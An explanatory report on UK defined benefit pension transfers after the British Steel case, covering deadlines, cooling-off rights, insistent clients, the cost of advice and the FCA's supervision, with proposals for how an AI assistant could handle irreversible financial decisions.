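The design does most harm when staying is the wrong choice and time is short. The invented member whose illness will probably kill her at 70 would gain about £80,000 by accepting a transfer value of £131,000. If a wrong transfer would cost her £10,000, then under the formula she should transfer when the chance that it is right is above 11%. If an assistant tells her to keep the pension because she can ask again next year, she may die before asking again.

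When abridged advice ends in "unclear" and a British adviser has reason to believe that the client is seriously ill or in serious financial difficulty, the adviser must explain how this could affect the charges for full advice under the exception to the fee ban. An assistant should likewise ask about health before it discusses waiting. If the user may be seriously ill, it should say that this is one of the clearest reasons to transfer and that they should see a specialist quickly. This comes close to recommending a transfer, and someone could invent an illness to get this response, but the specialist can ask for medical records.

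A referral does little for someone who cannot find or afford a specialist. The rule also gives the assistant nothing to recommend when every option is permanent, as may be the case for a member who is about to lose the right to transfer.

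## Deadlines, cooling-off periods and checks before the moment of no return

A British saver can still keep a defined benefit pension after asking for a transfer value, taking advice and even signing the application form. The transfer becomes irreversible slightly later, at a point that the *Pension Schemes Act 1993* fixes fairly precisely.

### Where the way back closes

The scheme calculates a transfer value as of a particular day, called the guarantee date. The member has three months from that date to apply in writing for the transfer. This period can start before the member receives the quotation, because the scheme may calculate the value some time before sending the quotation.

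A member who has applied can still withdraw by writing to the trustees, and can apply again later. But a withdrawal has no effect once the trustees have agreed with the new provider to use the money.

| Step | Time allowed | The member's way back |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Valid for three months from the guarantee date | Let it lapse |
| Advice | Usually within the same three months | Stay in the scheme |
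| Written application | Before the three months end | Withdraw in writing |
| Trustees' agreement with the new provider | No fixed date | None |
| Payment | Within six months of the guarantee date | None |
| New provider's cancellation period | Usually 30 days | Cancel the new contract only |

The trustees make their agreement with another office, so the member may not know it has been made. Once the trustees have paid, the Act releases them from any duty to provide the benefits.

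### What the right to cancel covers

The last row of the table covers the right to cancel under the FCA's *COBS 15 Cancellation*, last updated in April 2026. A consumer normally has 30 days to cancel a pension transfer contract without giving a reason. The rule binds the new provider but does not oblige the old scheme to take the member back.

Suppose a member moves £300,000 and cancels after ten days. The provider has to return the money within 30 days, but if pension law doesn't allow it to pay the member directly, it can send the money to another pension provider. If the investments have fallen by 4%, the provider may be able to pass on the loss and return £288,000. The member may also not get the adviser's fee back, and cancelling doesn't restore the guaranteed pension.

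So the right to cancel helps someone who chose the wrong provider but does very little for someone who should not have left the scheme. Providers may, but don't have to, replace part of the 30 days with at least 14 days in which the customer can withdraw before the contract begins. This is more useful to the member because the old scheme may not yet have committed the money.

Savers have already misunderstood the 30-day cancellation right in a simpler case, the withdrawal of tax-free cash. Before the 2024 Autumn Budget, many people took this cash from their pensions because they feared the government would restrict it. When no restriction came, some tried to reverse the withdrawal. Jones-Tinsley reports in *Cancellation rights don't apply to tax-free cash withdrawals* that they assumed the right applied, but the tax authority and the FCA confirmed that it did not. The tax authority, quoted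 in Corporate Adviser, gives a pension transfer contract as an example of something savers can cancel within 30 days.

An AI assistant could repeat that example to a steelworker and tell him he has 30 days to change his mind. This would be accurate about the contract but would badly mislead him about whether he can get his old pension back.

### Two deadlines in December 2017

The British Steel scheme issued many transfer values on 11 September 2017, the day Tata Steel UK made its payment to the scheme, and thousands more over the following two months. The first batch expired on 11 December. That was also the original Time to Choose deadline, which the trustees later moved to 22 December. A member who first learned about transfers from a pack that arrived on 11 October had 61 days before 11 December to find an adviser, get a recommendation and apply.

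Stefan Zaitschenko told the Work and Pensions Committee that the extension made the most difference to advisers. Most members had already started the process by then, and the advisers had to write the reports. News of the new date first came out in a journalist's tweet, and advisers contacted the members' Facebook group to ask whether the date was firm.

The rush also slowed the process. Derek Mulholland, the scheme's director of pensions, said some advisers called the pensions office repeatedly, hoping to move their clients up the queue, which kept staff from the work the callers were waiting for. The office brought in temporary staff but still "entered a downward spiral", according to the Rookes review, as quoted by IPE.

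Rich Caddy returned to an adviser he doubted because that adviser could meet the deadline. A deadline makes speed more important than judgement when people choose an adviser. Caddy also needed to know whether the new scheme, BSPS2, could go ahead, but he had to choose by 22 December, and the trustees would not know until they had assessed its finances at the end of January.

The trustees had a real reason for the timetable. Unless they finished before the end of March, the old scheme would owe an inflation increase on 1 April costing £200 million, which it did not have. Active Wealth's clients remembered Darren Reynolds inventing a threat to hurry them, but most of the pressure at British Steel came from genuine deadlines.

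### When doing nothing is also permanent

Someone under pressure would normally do well to wait, but British Steel members who did not reply stayed in the old scheme, which moved into the Pension Protection Fund (PPF), and could not leave it afterwards. Those who had not yet retired also lost the right to transfer.

The trustees sent postcards, bought press adverts and went on local radio to get replies. The scheme had 18,000 pensioners over 85, some of whom had not opened the envelope. Allan Johnston, the chair of trustees, said these pensioners had received their money every month for decades and saw no reason to change anything. About 25,000 members never chose, according to the UK Parliament committee.

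By mid-December 84,000 members had replied, and 89% had chosen BSPS2. If the 25,000 who made no choice would have split the same way, about 22,000 of them ended up in the PPF but would have preferred the new scheme. That is more than six times the estimated number who received unsuitable advice to transfer. Each probably lost much less than those who were badly advised, because members who had already retired kept their full pension and gave up only part of its future increases.

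The trustees and unions had asked the government to let them move members automatically where BSPS2 was clearly better. The Secretary of State insisted that the default must be the status quo, for fear that less scrupulous schemes would use the precedent. That worry was reasonable, but the status quo was about to disappear, which caused confusion even at the hearing. When the committee's chair asked Zaitschenko whether he meant that most members should stay in the scheme, Caddy cut in to say this was not right. According to Pensions Expert, the Rookes review later recommended changing the law, for example to allow a partial default into a new scheme.

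An AI assistant that tells every worried user to do nothing for now would have sent these people into the PPF. Before it suggests waiting, it needs to find out what will happen at the deadline if the user does nothing, and whether the user can change that afterwards.

If a member of a healthy scheme misses the deadline, the quotation usually lapses and the pension continues. Missing it can still cost a lot for someone who has good reason to leave. In one case that went to the Pensions Ombudsman, which settles pension disputes, a quotation from January 2002 lapsed, and the trustees said the transfer value would have been about £95,000 lower that October. The member still had his pension, and he could pay £100 plus tax for a new quotation or wait until the following January for a free one.

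### Whether people use the right to cancel

A cooling-off period might protect members better if it came before the money moved. Evidence from other purchases suggests that its design matters a lot.

American law nearly adopted the better rule in 1968. According to *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014), the House of Representatives voted to make lenders explain certain loans secured on a home at least three days before the borrower signed. Negotiators from the two chambers replaced this with a right to cancel within three days after signing, and left no record of why.

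In 2010 Sovern's assistants telephoned 1,875 businesses, mostly home improvement contractors, and found 155 that gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. Of these, 35% said customers never cancelled, and another 29% said fewer than one in a hundred did. Only 3% said a tenth or more cancelled. These figures are the sellers' own estimates, and only about one in nine of the businesses called agreed to answer.

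The right to cancel may be useful even if few customers use it. Sovern told Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024) that sellers might be offering better deals because customers can back out. But in his paper he doubts that cancellations are common enough to deter dishonest sellers, and businesses told him that the right cost them little or nothing.

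Sovern describes a 1981 survey that suggests another reason why few people use cooling-off rights. Researchers working for the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, questioned more than 1,400 consumers, many of whom had bought something at home or at work. None had used the three-day right to cancel. About 82% of the buyers received their goods only after the three days had passed, and only seven people had been dissatisfied before delivery. Most buyers therefore had nothing to regret until it was too late to cancel. A pension transfer is an extreme example, because it takes the buyer 20 or 30 years to find out what he has bought.

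Some of the dissatisfied buyers had not wanted to offend the salesperson. The group was very small, but former British Steel members told the FCA something similar about complaining.

The right to cancel can also help close a sale. Research at Deakin University for an Australian consumer group found that people who were offered a cooling-off period almost never cancelled, even when cancelling might have been in their interests. In The New Daily's *'Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us'* (2016), Paul Harrison, who led the research, said that mentioning the period was a conscious tactic, because getting a signature on the night was critical. A customer who thinks a decision is reversible will take less care over it. A chatbot could reassure users in the same way about a pension transfer, even though the transfer is irreversible.

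Telling customers about their right to cancel in person, as well as in writing, seems to make them more likely to use it. In Sovern's survey, 53% of the sellers who gave only written notice said that nobody cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told customers in person. Sellers who do both may differ in other ways, but the gap is wide. An assistant should therefore explain in the conversation what the user can and cannot undo, and not leave it to the terms and conditions.

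The other change is to treat a customer's silence as a decision not to buy. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports that around 30% of consumers responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. Harrison proposes an opt-in clause, also published by the Consumer Action Law Centre, that requires the customer to confirm the purchase after time to think.

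Suppose 100 people sign a transfer form and, after a fortnight's thought, 30 of them would rather stay. If the transfer goes ahead unless they cancel, and only two of the 30 do so, 28 people lose a pension they wanted to keep. If it goes ahead only when they confirm, perhaps ten of the 70 who still want to leave forget to do so and have to ask for another quotation. Forgetting to confirm is usually much easier to put right than forgetting to cancel.

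### Whether waiting improves the decision

Many governments impose compulsory waits before marriage, divorce and sterilisation. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) describes these waits as separating the choice from the action. The hope is that people will think better in the meantime.

The clearest evidence on money comes from a Mexican lender that made online loans of about $75 to $150. In *Too Fast, Too Furious*, Burlando, Kuhnk and Prina (2023) studied 11,512 of these loans. The lender paid them out in batches a few times a day. Someone who applied just before a batch closed got the money soon, while someone who applied just after had to wait for the next one. Borrowers did not know when batches closed, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike.

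Missing a batch roughly doubled the wait for a loan, adding nearly ten hours. Repayment rose by 5.6 percentage points, which cut the risk of default by about a fifth, since about 27% of all the loans went unpaid.

Borrowers could not easily back out once they had applied, and the delay did not make them more likely to do so. Burlando and colleagues think the borrowers used the money differently. The delay's effect came mainly from married borrowers whose loans arrived the next day, perhaps because they discussed the loan with their partner overnight.

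This is good evidence that a short delay can change what people do with money, but a borrower about to gamble $100 is not much like a steelworker who has spent two years losing faith in Tata. The theory behind cooling-off periods is that a salesman's influence wears off after he leaves. At British Steel, the employer had caused the anger and workmates shared it, so a member could wait a fortnight and feel just the same. A wait is more likely to help if something happens during it, such as a conversation with a partner who will also have to live on the money.

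Researchers could test whether a chatbot's influence fades the way a salesman's does. The fund and bookshop experiments recorded people's choices soon after a single conversation, so they can't show what those people would have chosen a week later. Few people in the bookshop changed their minds after learning about the sponsorship, but they reconsidered almost at once, with nobody else to ask.

### Checks before a transfer

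British law imposes a wait on transfers out of collective schemes, where members share a fund that aims to pay them an income but doesn't guarantee it. When a member asks to leave, the *Pension Schemes Act 1993* requires the trustees to send written notice of the transfer value, then wait three weeks before they agree anything with a new provider. An agreement made too early is void. Members can give up the wait by consenting in writing, which a persistent adviser could presumably get them to do. The Act has no such wait for defined benefit members, who have more to lose, and relies mainly on the duty to take advice.

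Since 1 October 2020, advisers have had to get evidence that the client can show they understand the risks before finalising a recommendation to transfer, and keep a record of it. The FCA also made advisers put a one-page summary of the recommendation, charges and risks at the front of the report, and deliver the report in good time before any transaction. Active Wealth's letters usually reached clients after the firm had started to move the money, so their timing alone would have broken these rules.

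When the FCA consulted on the check, many firms said they already did it. A few did not see how to prove that a client understood, and thought proving it was outside an adviser's job. The FCA replied that advisers have to explain the risks in a way the client can understand and show that the explanation worked.

The check's weakness is that the firm running it may want the client to pass. Active Wealth invented its clients' risk tolerance on application forms, and could have invented their understanding too. Even an honest adviser who is keen on transfers may accept "I know it's not guaranteed" as evidence of understanding, although a client can say that without knowing what he would live on at 88.

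Trustees must also check for scams. The Act lets the government set conditions that a member must meet before trustees can pay, including taking guidance. Under regulations in force since 30 November 2021, trustees must refuse the transfer if they find a serious warning sign, or red flag. If they find a lesser sign, or amber flag, the member must first attend a free guidance appointment with MoneyHelper, a public service, and prove to the trustees that they attended. The payment deadline does not apply while a condition remains unmet.

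The appointment covers the signs of a scam, and the person giving it does not judge whether the transfer is suitable. It might also have missed much of what went wrong in 2017, because checking only the first stage of a transfer would have revealed nothing odd. Henry Tapper told MPs that steelworkers' money usually went first into personal pensions run by reputable organisations, and only then into the funds with high exit fees.

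Trustees have not used the flags consistently either. Actuarial Post's *Concerns around pension cashback offers in transfer review* quotes a commentator on an FCA review of transfers, who says some schemes used to raise an amber flag merely because the new pension held overseas investments. The commentator thought this had become less common among the providers the FCA examined. The review did not cover trustee-run schemes, which include defined benefit schemes, and the commentator suspected the practice was much more widespread there.

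Suppose 10 transfers in every 1,000 are scams, and the flags catch eight of them. If the system also flags 300 legitimate transfers because they involve overseas investments, fewer than 3% of the people sent to a guidance appointment are facing a scam, and both they and the staff will soon treat it as a formality. If it flags only 50 legitimate transfers, the share rises to about 14%.

### A wait, a second conversation and an unsent form

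These findings suggest how an AI assistant could handle a pension transfer or another irreversible choice. They come from loans, doorstep sales and pension rules, so a company would need to test each part of this approach on its own users.

The waiting period should fall before the trustees commit the money, and the assistant should count back from the deadline to make room for it. A quotation lasts about 13 weeks. If finding an adviser takes two weeks, the advice takes six and the wait takes two, the user has to begin within three weeks of the guarantee date. If the user begins too late, say in week eight, and the scheme is healthy, the assistant should suggest letting the quotation lapse and asking for another. If the right to transfer is about to end, or the user is seriously ill, it should shorten the wait and help the user reach a specialist quickly.

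After the wait, the user should return for a second conversation in a fresh session. A language model works from the text of the conversation, so in the old session it would still have the user's complaints about the employer and its own arguments for leaving. The new session should keep the facts, such as the user's age, health and other income, and drop the arguments. The assistant could go ahead only if it found a good enough reason in both sessions to refer the user for full advice.

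If each session wrongly let through 20% of the people who should stay, and the errors were independent, only 4% would get through both. If each wrongly stopped 10% of those with a good case for leaving, 19% of them would be refused at least once, so they would need a way to appeal to a human specialist. In practice the errors would overlap, because the same model would repeat some of its mistakes and a user who left out a debt the first time might leave it out again.

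**Explaining it back.** Before the irreversible step, the user should say in their own words what they are giving up, because ticking a box does not show that they understand it. The invented member with a £10,000 pension might have to state what the scheme would pay her at 90, what her husband would receive if she died first, and when a £220,000 pot would run out if its investments only kept up with inflation. The assistant would compare her answers with the scheme's documents. If she thought the pot would last for life, the assistant would explain why it might not and ask again on another day. It should not give her the answer and then accept it when she repeats it a moment later. A company that gains from the transfer should not set the pass mark.

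An AI agent, meaning an assistant that can act on the user's behalf, could request the quotation, collect documents and fill in the application, but it should not be able to submit it. The 1993 Act makes this restriction fairly easy to apply to pensions, because an application counts once the member has delivered it by hand or sent it by registered or recorded post. The agent should also draft a withdrawal letter, so that the user has both documents from the start, and warn the user that the application can't be withdrawn once the trustees have reached an agreement with the new provider.

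An agent that asks "Shall I go ahead?" at every small step will train its users to press yes out of habit, much as too many amber flags would. It should act without asking when the user can easily reverse the result, and ask only before a step that cannot be undone.

A company can test whether people read that last request. In a trial with invented pensions, it could put an obvious error in the final summary, such as a transfer value with a digit missing or a pension in someone else's name, and count how many users approve it. If most of them do, the confirmation is more useful as a record for the company than as a safeguard for the user, and the user's protection has to come from the wait and the second conversation.

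## Savers who want to transfer against advice or cannot get any

Fee rules, warnings and waiting periods make it harder to leave a defined benefit scheme. This benefits most members, but some still want to transfer after careful thought, and others would gain from a transfer but can't find anyone to advise them. Between April 2015 and September 2018, firms advised about 73,000 people to stay, and over 9,500 of them (around 13%) transferred anyway, according to the FCA.

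Many savers had decided to transfer before they met an adviser. Alan Chan, an adviser quoted in Ellis's *Insistent DB transfer clients on the rise, adviser warns*, described people who "come in off the street" and ask to move their pensions into investments they have already picked.

### What happens when a client insists

The law makes these people take advice but not follow it. The FCA's *COBS 9.5A Additional guidance for firms with insistent clients* (2018) explains how a firm can act for them and still meet the regulator's binding rules on clear communication and clients' best interests:

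1. The firm recommends staying, with reasons the client can understand.
2. If the client still wants to leave, the firm repeats that it does not recommend the transfer, explains why, and sets out the risks.
3. The client acknowledges that the transfer goes against the recommendation and is their own request, in their own words where possible.
4. The firm keeps a record of the process and the acknowledgement.
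5. If the client also wants advice on where to invest the money, the firm makes clear that this does not change its first recommendation.

A firm does not have to go beyond the first step. The regulator let advisers decide whether to process such a transfer, as Ellis reported in *FCA ready to leave insistent clients in advisers' hands*. In one of the FCA's examples of good practice, a client refused to acknowledge the risks and kept repeating that he had a legal right to transfer. The firm normally acted for insistent clients but turned this one away because it could not show that he was making an informed decision.

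A client whose adviser refuses to arrange the transfer can take the confirmation of advice to another firm. Since October 2020, that firm has had to find out what the adviser recommended and refuse to arrange the transfer if the client does not understand the consequences of ignoring the recommendation.

The right to transfer can still be hard to use. WealthBriefing's *When customers refuse to follow compliant personal recommendations* noted that some advice firms would not deal with insistent clients, and that many pension providers would not accept a transfer without a positive recommendation. These providers may well be trying to protect savers, but their policy gives a determined client a reason to avoid careful advisers, who might honestly recommend staying, and to look for a careless one who will recommend the transfer.

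The process also fails when a firm undermines its own advice. One firm recommended that many clients stay in their schemes, and nearly all of them then "insisted" on transferring. Years later, some recalled the adviser telling them, "I have to say don't transfer but you'll be fine". Another firm advised a client who wanted to retire at 60 not to transfer, but mentioned only in passing that the scheme would pay an unreduced pension from that age. The client insisted on leaving without properly understanding that the scheme could help them retire at 60.

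### Whether firms relabelled their clients

After the ban on contingent charging, the FCA feared that firms would turn ordinary clients into insistent ones, who transfer against advice. A firm could no longer earn more from the initial advice if the client transferred, but it could still charge every year for managing the pot. If it recorded a recommendation to stay and the client transferred anyway, it could collect that charge and have a defence if the client later complained.

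Bridger and colleagues found no evidence of this. The number of insistent-client transfers fell along with the rest of the market. Among people advised to stay, the share who transferred anyway rose to a little over 12%, just under the 13% the FCA had assumed.

That 13% is a poor benchmark because it comes from 2015 to 2018, when Active Wealth was recording clients as insistent even though they believed they were following its advice. A market-wide share can also hide a few bad firms. If one firm in twenty raised its rate from 12% to 30% and the others did not change, the overall share would rise by less than one percentage point.

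The FCA's guidance describes a firm with a 30% rate of insistent clients, meaning those who transfer against advice. This came to light only because another firm considering buying the business asked why so much money was going into defined contribution pensions when the records showed advisers telling most clients to stay. An earlier FCA review of transfers where employers had improved the offer found insistent clients in 59% of cases and disclosure failings in 74%, according to Financial Planning Today's *FCA this is how you deal with insistent clients*.

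### Advice that is compulsory and hard to find

Some complaints to the FCA come from people who can't find an adviser, or who resent having to look for one. The number of firms with permission to advise on transfers fell from about 3,000 in 2019 to 1,048 by May 2023, according to MoneyAge's *DB pension transfer market in a 'slump' amid adviser exodus*. The ban on contingent charging explains only part of this fall.

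Insurance costs explain some of the rest. The median premium rose from about £20,400 in March 2019 to £50,400 in September 2022, or from 2.0% to 3.2% of the median firm's income. For many firms transfers were a sideline, so the increase could take up much of what they earned from them. Suppose a firm gives full advice to ten people a year at £4,000 each, and its insurer adds £30,000 to the premium because of that work. The firm has £10,000 left to pay for at least 200 hours of advice, and will probably stop offering it.

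Savers benefited when some firms stopped advising on transfers. Richards (2020), in *Backstage with Keith Richards*, reports that the FCA gave detailed feedback to over 1,600 firms and that more than 700 then gave up their permission. Richards, who ran a professional body for advisers, still feared that the 2020 rules would damage trust in advice and access to it.

A shortage of specialists cannot fully explain why some savers go without advice. In the year to March 2020, firms advised about 16 people per transfer specialist. Four years later they advised fewer than six, so price, firms' caution and lower transfer values were probably keeping people away too.

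The cost of advice weighs most on people with small pensions. A fee of £3,000 is 1% of a £300,000 transfer value but 7.5% of one worth £40,000. Several savers have petitioned the UK Parliament about this. One petition, *Change requirement to get advice on transferring DB pension*, called for raising the threshold for compulsory advice from £30,000 to £100,000, on the grounds that the rule denied people freedom of choice. It attracted 12 signatures, so it doesn't show how many people agree.

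Another petition, *Allow opt out from financial advice for old Defined Benefit schemes*, proposed letting members of retirement age opt out of advice on funds below £250,000. That would cover many people, since the average pension that firms advised on in the year to March 2024 was worth about £194,000.

In *Pensions*, a written answer to Parliament in October 2025, the pensions minister defended the £30,000 advice threshold (Bell, 2025). He said that advice makes savers aware of valuable guarantees before they give them up, and warned that raising the threshold carried risks. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Future consultation planned on £30,000 transfer advice threshold* reports that the government nevertheless plans to consult on increasing it in line with inflation. At a real discount rate of 2%, £30,000 is the transfer value of a pension of about £2,300 a year from age 65 for the invented member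 aged 50. If the threshold rose to £42,000, members of that age with pensions of up to about £3,200 a year could transfer without advice.

The FCA expected its ban to put off some people who should have transferred, and in three of its four scenarios it assumed that each of them would lose £52,500. It put the cost of an unsuitable transfer at £56,000. Two of every three people the ban deterred should have stayed in their schemes, so the ban appears to prevent much more loss than it causes.

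But in many cases those two would have been correctly advised to stay. On the FCA's figures, 52% of people who took advice should have kept their pensions and 22% received unsuitable advice to transfer, so someone who should have stayed had about a 42% chance (22 ÷ 52) of being badly advised. Deterring two such people prevents about 0.85 bad transfers and saves roughly £47,000, slightly less than the £52,500 that the third person loses.

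This calculation leaves out the fees all three people save and any improvement in the advice everyone else receives. The FCA also considered £52,500 generous, because staying in a scheme often does little harm. Even so, the loss of access is large enough to count against the ban.

### How much satisfaction proves

The case for protecting people who transfer looks weaker if most of them are glad they did. The FCA's survey of May 2024 found net satisfaction of 68%, meaning that satisfied respondents outnumbered dissatisfied ones by 68 percentage points. With 218 respondents, chance alone could move that figure by about eight points either way.

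The choice of respondents matters more, because the question went to people still building up defined contribution pensions, many of whom had probably not yet tried to live on the money. Bridger and colleagues warn that the harm may not appear until years later, and that such a small sample may miss the worst cases, where people have received compensation.

Some respondents may have had good reason to be pleased, because they probably left when transfer values were near their peak in late 2021. But people can also be satisfied with bad advice. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, investors whose chatbot had promoted the worse fund were satisfied with its advice.

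Satisfaction is better evidence of how people feel than of whether they will run out of money. A former steelworker who sleeps better because Tata is no longer involved in his pension has gained a real benefit that comparing incomes would miss. The FCA would learn more by asking the same 218 people again at 75 and 85.

### A considered choice and an invisible loss

Suppose the invented member reaches 65 and can take either £10,000 a year for life or a pot of £220,000. She chooses the pot and plans to spend £15,000 a year while she is fit enough to travel. She knows that the money will run out when she is 79 if it only keeps pace with inflation, and she expects her state pension and her house to be enough after that. An adviser may think this unwise but can't prove her wrong by arithmetic, because her sums are right and she cares more about her sixties than her eighties.

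A second member makes the same choice, on a form that looks identical, because she mistakenly thinks £15,000 a year will last for life. Stopping her, or at least correcting her, helps her get what she wants.

People who favour strong protection can point out that the first member may also be wrong in a way she cannot see yet. Present bias makes a sum today look better than an income later, and she does not know from experience what she will need at 85. Her husband may have to live on what is left of the money. Most people correct their spending after a few bad choices, but she can make this transfer only once.

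Defenders of autonomy can reply that these arguments would also justify stopping adults from doing many things they are free to do. People with defined contribution pensions can take their whole pot at 55 and spend it without having to pay for advice first. The petition for an opt-out below £250,000 relied on this comparison. The cases differ, since a defined benefit member gives up a guarantee that may cost far more to buy back, but that does not show that the state knows better than she does how to spend her retirement.

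Compulsory advice works as a compromise when it corrects members who are mistaken and leaves those who still want to transfer free to go ahead. It stops working as one when members cannot find an adviser, or when nobody will carry out a transfer without a positive recommendation. Advisers can then block transfers, a power Parliament did not give them.

### Answering a user who has already decided

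An AI assistant faces the same choice that Panacea Adviser (2016) described for human advisers. Some advisers thought it safest to give their advice and stop acting for a client who rejected it. Others thought that a client who was going to transfer anyway was better off with an adviser who could still protect some of the client's interests.

Whether an assistant does less harm by refusing or by helping depends on what users do after a refusal. Suppose 100 users who should stay in their pension schemes have decided to leave. If the assistant refuses to discuss it further, 20 drop the idea and 80 go ahead with help from elsewhere, and 30 of those 80 end up in expensive funds. If it keeps helping, 90 go ahead but only five end up in expensive funds. If each wrong transfer loses £60,000 and each expensive fund loses another £40,000, refusing costs the users £6.0 million and helping costs them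 £5.6 million.

If refusing led 30 users to decide against transferring, and the same proportion of the others chose expensive funds, refusing would cost about £5.25 million and be the better policy. Nobody has measured how people respond when an assistant declines to help with a pension transfer, so a company would have to find out.

The insistent-client process suggests a middle course. The assistant should say once, clearly and with reasons specific to the user, that it thinks the transfer is a mistake. It should not attribute the warning to company policy, as an adviser does by saying "I have to say don't transfer". It can then help the user compare charges, spot exit fees and find out what the scheme would pay at the age he wants to retire, but should leave the application to him.

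An AI assistant should not help a saver get past the remaining safeguards. If he asks what to tell the adviser to get a transfer recommended, answering would undermine the fact-find, the only stage at which a qualified person might discover that he has no other savings. The assistant can instead help him prepare an accurate account of his finances.

It is harder to tell a settled preference from one produced by pressure, because the user may not know which he has. One way is to ask whether he would feel the same without the suspected pressure. For example, the assistant could ask a steelworker whether he would still want to leave if his employer were sound or the offer had no deadline. If he says yes because he wants to stop shift work at 58 and has worked out what he will live on, his reason does not depend on Tata. If he says no, he should hear what the Pension Protection Fund would pay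 him before he does anything else.

The FCA's examples of good practice include an advice firm that also asked clients what might make them regret their decision. An assistant could ask this too, since someone who answers "nothing" may not have thought about living to 95.

Such questions will sometimes misjudge people. Fluent users can give good reasons for a decision they made in anger, and others know exactly what they want but explain it badly. Pressure can also push people towards something they already wanted, as it may have done for David Neilly, who distrusted his employer and had long wanted to stop work before 65. The assistant should therefore use the answers to decide what to explain next and what to suggest the adviser asks about, not as a test the user has to pass before it will talk to him.

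## Supervision, records and compensation

By 2017 advisers had to treat a transfer as unsuitable unless the facts clearly showed otherwise, but nearly half of the advice British Steel members received did not meet that rule. Firms judged their own recommendations, and the regulator checked a sample of their files, usually long after the clients' money had moved.

On 26 March 2026 the Complaints Commissioner (2026), who investigates complaints about the UK's financial regulators, reported on complaints against the FCA from 189 former scheme members. The Commissioner upheld the main complaint, that the FCA had been "consistently behind the curve" in anticipating, preventing and responding to bad advice. The Commissioner considered the advisers the primary cause of the losses but thought the FCA had contributed to them.

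### What the FCA knew in 2017

In 2014, an FCA review of this market had highlighted the danger of unsuitable advice when employers restructure their pension schemes. The FCA's checks on client files between October 2015 and March 2016 found systemic problems, and a second round, which began in December 2016, found more poor advice.

So the FCA had good reason to expect bad advice when one of the country's largest schemes asked its members to choose. But it did not know which firms were advising them. Without a list, it could not inspect the busiest firms, warn their clients or stop those firms taking on new ones. The Commissioner called this a fundamental failure, because the FCA could have written to every firm with permission to advise on transfers, and later did.

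The scheme's administrators could have supplied many of the advisers' names, since they checked advisers against the FCA's register before releasing any money. The Rookes review found in 2019 that the FCA and the Pensions Regulator had made matters worse by sharing information poorly.

### Fees first, claims later

Most of the advisers worked for small firms, and no rule limited how many transfers a firm could recommend relative to its capital. A firm with £20,000 of capital that recommended 50 transfers at £6,000 each would collect £300,000. If 20 of those clients later proved to be owed £57,000 each, about the average offered to British Steel members, the firm would owe £1.14 million. The Commissioner described the capital rules for such firms as "manifestly unfit" for what happened at British Steel.

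Firms also have to hold professional indemnity insurance against such claims. These policies generally cover claims made while the policy is in force, regardless of when the firm gave the advice, so a firm that loses its insurance can also lose cover for advice it has already given. The Commissioner found that the FCA's insurance rules were unclear, that some British Steel advisers broke them by holding too little cover, and that the FCA did not notice in time.

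If a firm already owes more than it has, it loses little from one more bad transfer. It collects another £6,000, and the cost of the claim falls on the client or on the Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS), which compensates clients of failed firms and charges the rest of the industry for it.

### Where the FCA disagreed

The FCA (2026) rejected these findings the same day and said any assessment should allow for what it knew at the time. It considered its rules appropriate, said firms were responsible for following them, and pointed out that more than half of the advice was suitable. That proportion is a weak defence of rules that told advisers to start by assuming a transfer was unsuitable.

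The FCA also said that it could not have banned contingent charging immediately, because major rule changes need a consultation and a cost-benefit analysis, and because a sudden ban might have left members unable to find an adviser. The legal point is fair for the autumn of 2017, but the Commissioner also criticised the FCA over the years before that. The worry about access is less persuasive, because when the FCA did ban the fees, it argued that people who went without advice would usually keep a guaranteed pension and come to little harm.

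The FCA denied that its insurance rules were unclear. It could not force insurers to offer cover, and it did not want to drive small firms out of the market and leave savers with fewer advisers. Firms without insurance had to hold more capital, and the FCA restricted the business of some of them.

The two sides come closest to agreeing on data-sharing, which the FCA accepts could have been better. The FCA says that within days of receiving intelligence about British Steel in November 2017 it sought data from the Pensions Regulator, held seminars for advisers and met the trustees. By then the Time to Choose had been running for five weeks.

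The Commissioner did not uphold the other two complaints, in which former members said that the FCA had been slow to use its enforcement powers, both generally and against two particular firms. The Commissioner found the FCA's action against those two firms reasonable and saw no undue delay in the other cases it pursued. However, the Commissioner could make no finding on how well enforcement worked across all the firms that advised British Steel members, because the FCA has never assessed this.

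Members also complained that compensation had been slow and unfair. Much of this was outside the Commissioner's powers, including the formula for calculating awards and any delays by firms. The Commissioner could consider whether the FCA had unreasonably rejected a better scheme, but found that nobody had proposed a sufficiently developed one to the FCA.

The Commissioner also asked the FCA to publish a clear evaluation of what it had learned. The FCA declined, saying it had already done so in earlier publications. The Commissioner urged it to reconsider, particularly about capital.

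### Returns, file tests and frozen assets

The FCA began to collect more data from advisers in 2018, and in 2021 it made reporting on pension transfers a formal requirement. Firms now send returns twice a year, which in a normal market can reveal a firm that recommends a transfer to almost everyone. The returns are too slow for a rush like the one at British Steel, where the Time to Choose period lasted 12 weeks and members had until February 2018 to send the remaining paperwork. A firm's return for the second half of 2017 would have reached the FCA after most of the firm's clients had applied.

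The FCA's January 2019 agreement with the Pensions Regulator and other public bodies would probably have been more useful. It commits them to share intelligence early, so that the FCA can learn of a large restructuring before advisers start recruiting clients.

The FCA also built the Defined Benefit Advice Assessment Tool, a standard test of whether the advice in a client file was suitable. Using the same test for every firm makes it possible to compare them, and the FCA can check firms' assessments of their own past advice against it. Clients can also use a version of the tool to find out whether the advice they received may have been unsuitable.

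In April 2022 the FCA made emergency rules to stop firms that had advised British Steel pension members from disposing of assets they might need for compensation. Without such a rule, an owner who expects claims can take the cash out of the firm and close it. The FCA had previously imposed these restrictions one firm at a time, where it had evidence that assets were disappearing. It says it lacked early evidence of a wider problem. The Commissioner saw no clear justification for waiting until more than four years after the transfers.

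### When the adviser writes the file

A file test is only as reliable as the file, which the adviser writes. Any one of Active Wealth's letters could have passed for cautious advice, and investigators could see the fraud only when they compared many files and asked the clients what they remembered.

An honest adviser can also produce a misleading file. Suppose a client says he might like to help his daughter with a house deposit one day, and the adviser writes "client needs access to capital for family". A reviewer will see a need for flexibility that supports a transfer. The client's vaguer remark is not in the file, and nobody can go back and ask whether he would have given up £10,000 a year to help her.

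The standard test would catch an adviser who recorded that a client depended on his pension and recommended a transfer anyway, but not one who recorded the wrong facts. To detect such errors, a reviewer needs evidence the adviser did not create, such as the scheme's own figures, the client's account or a recording of the meeting.

### What British Steel members were offered

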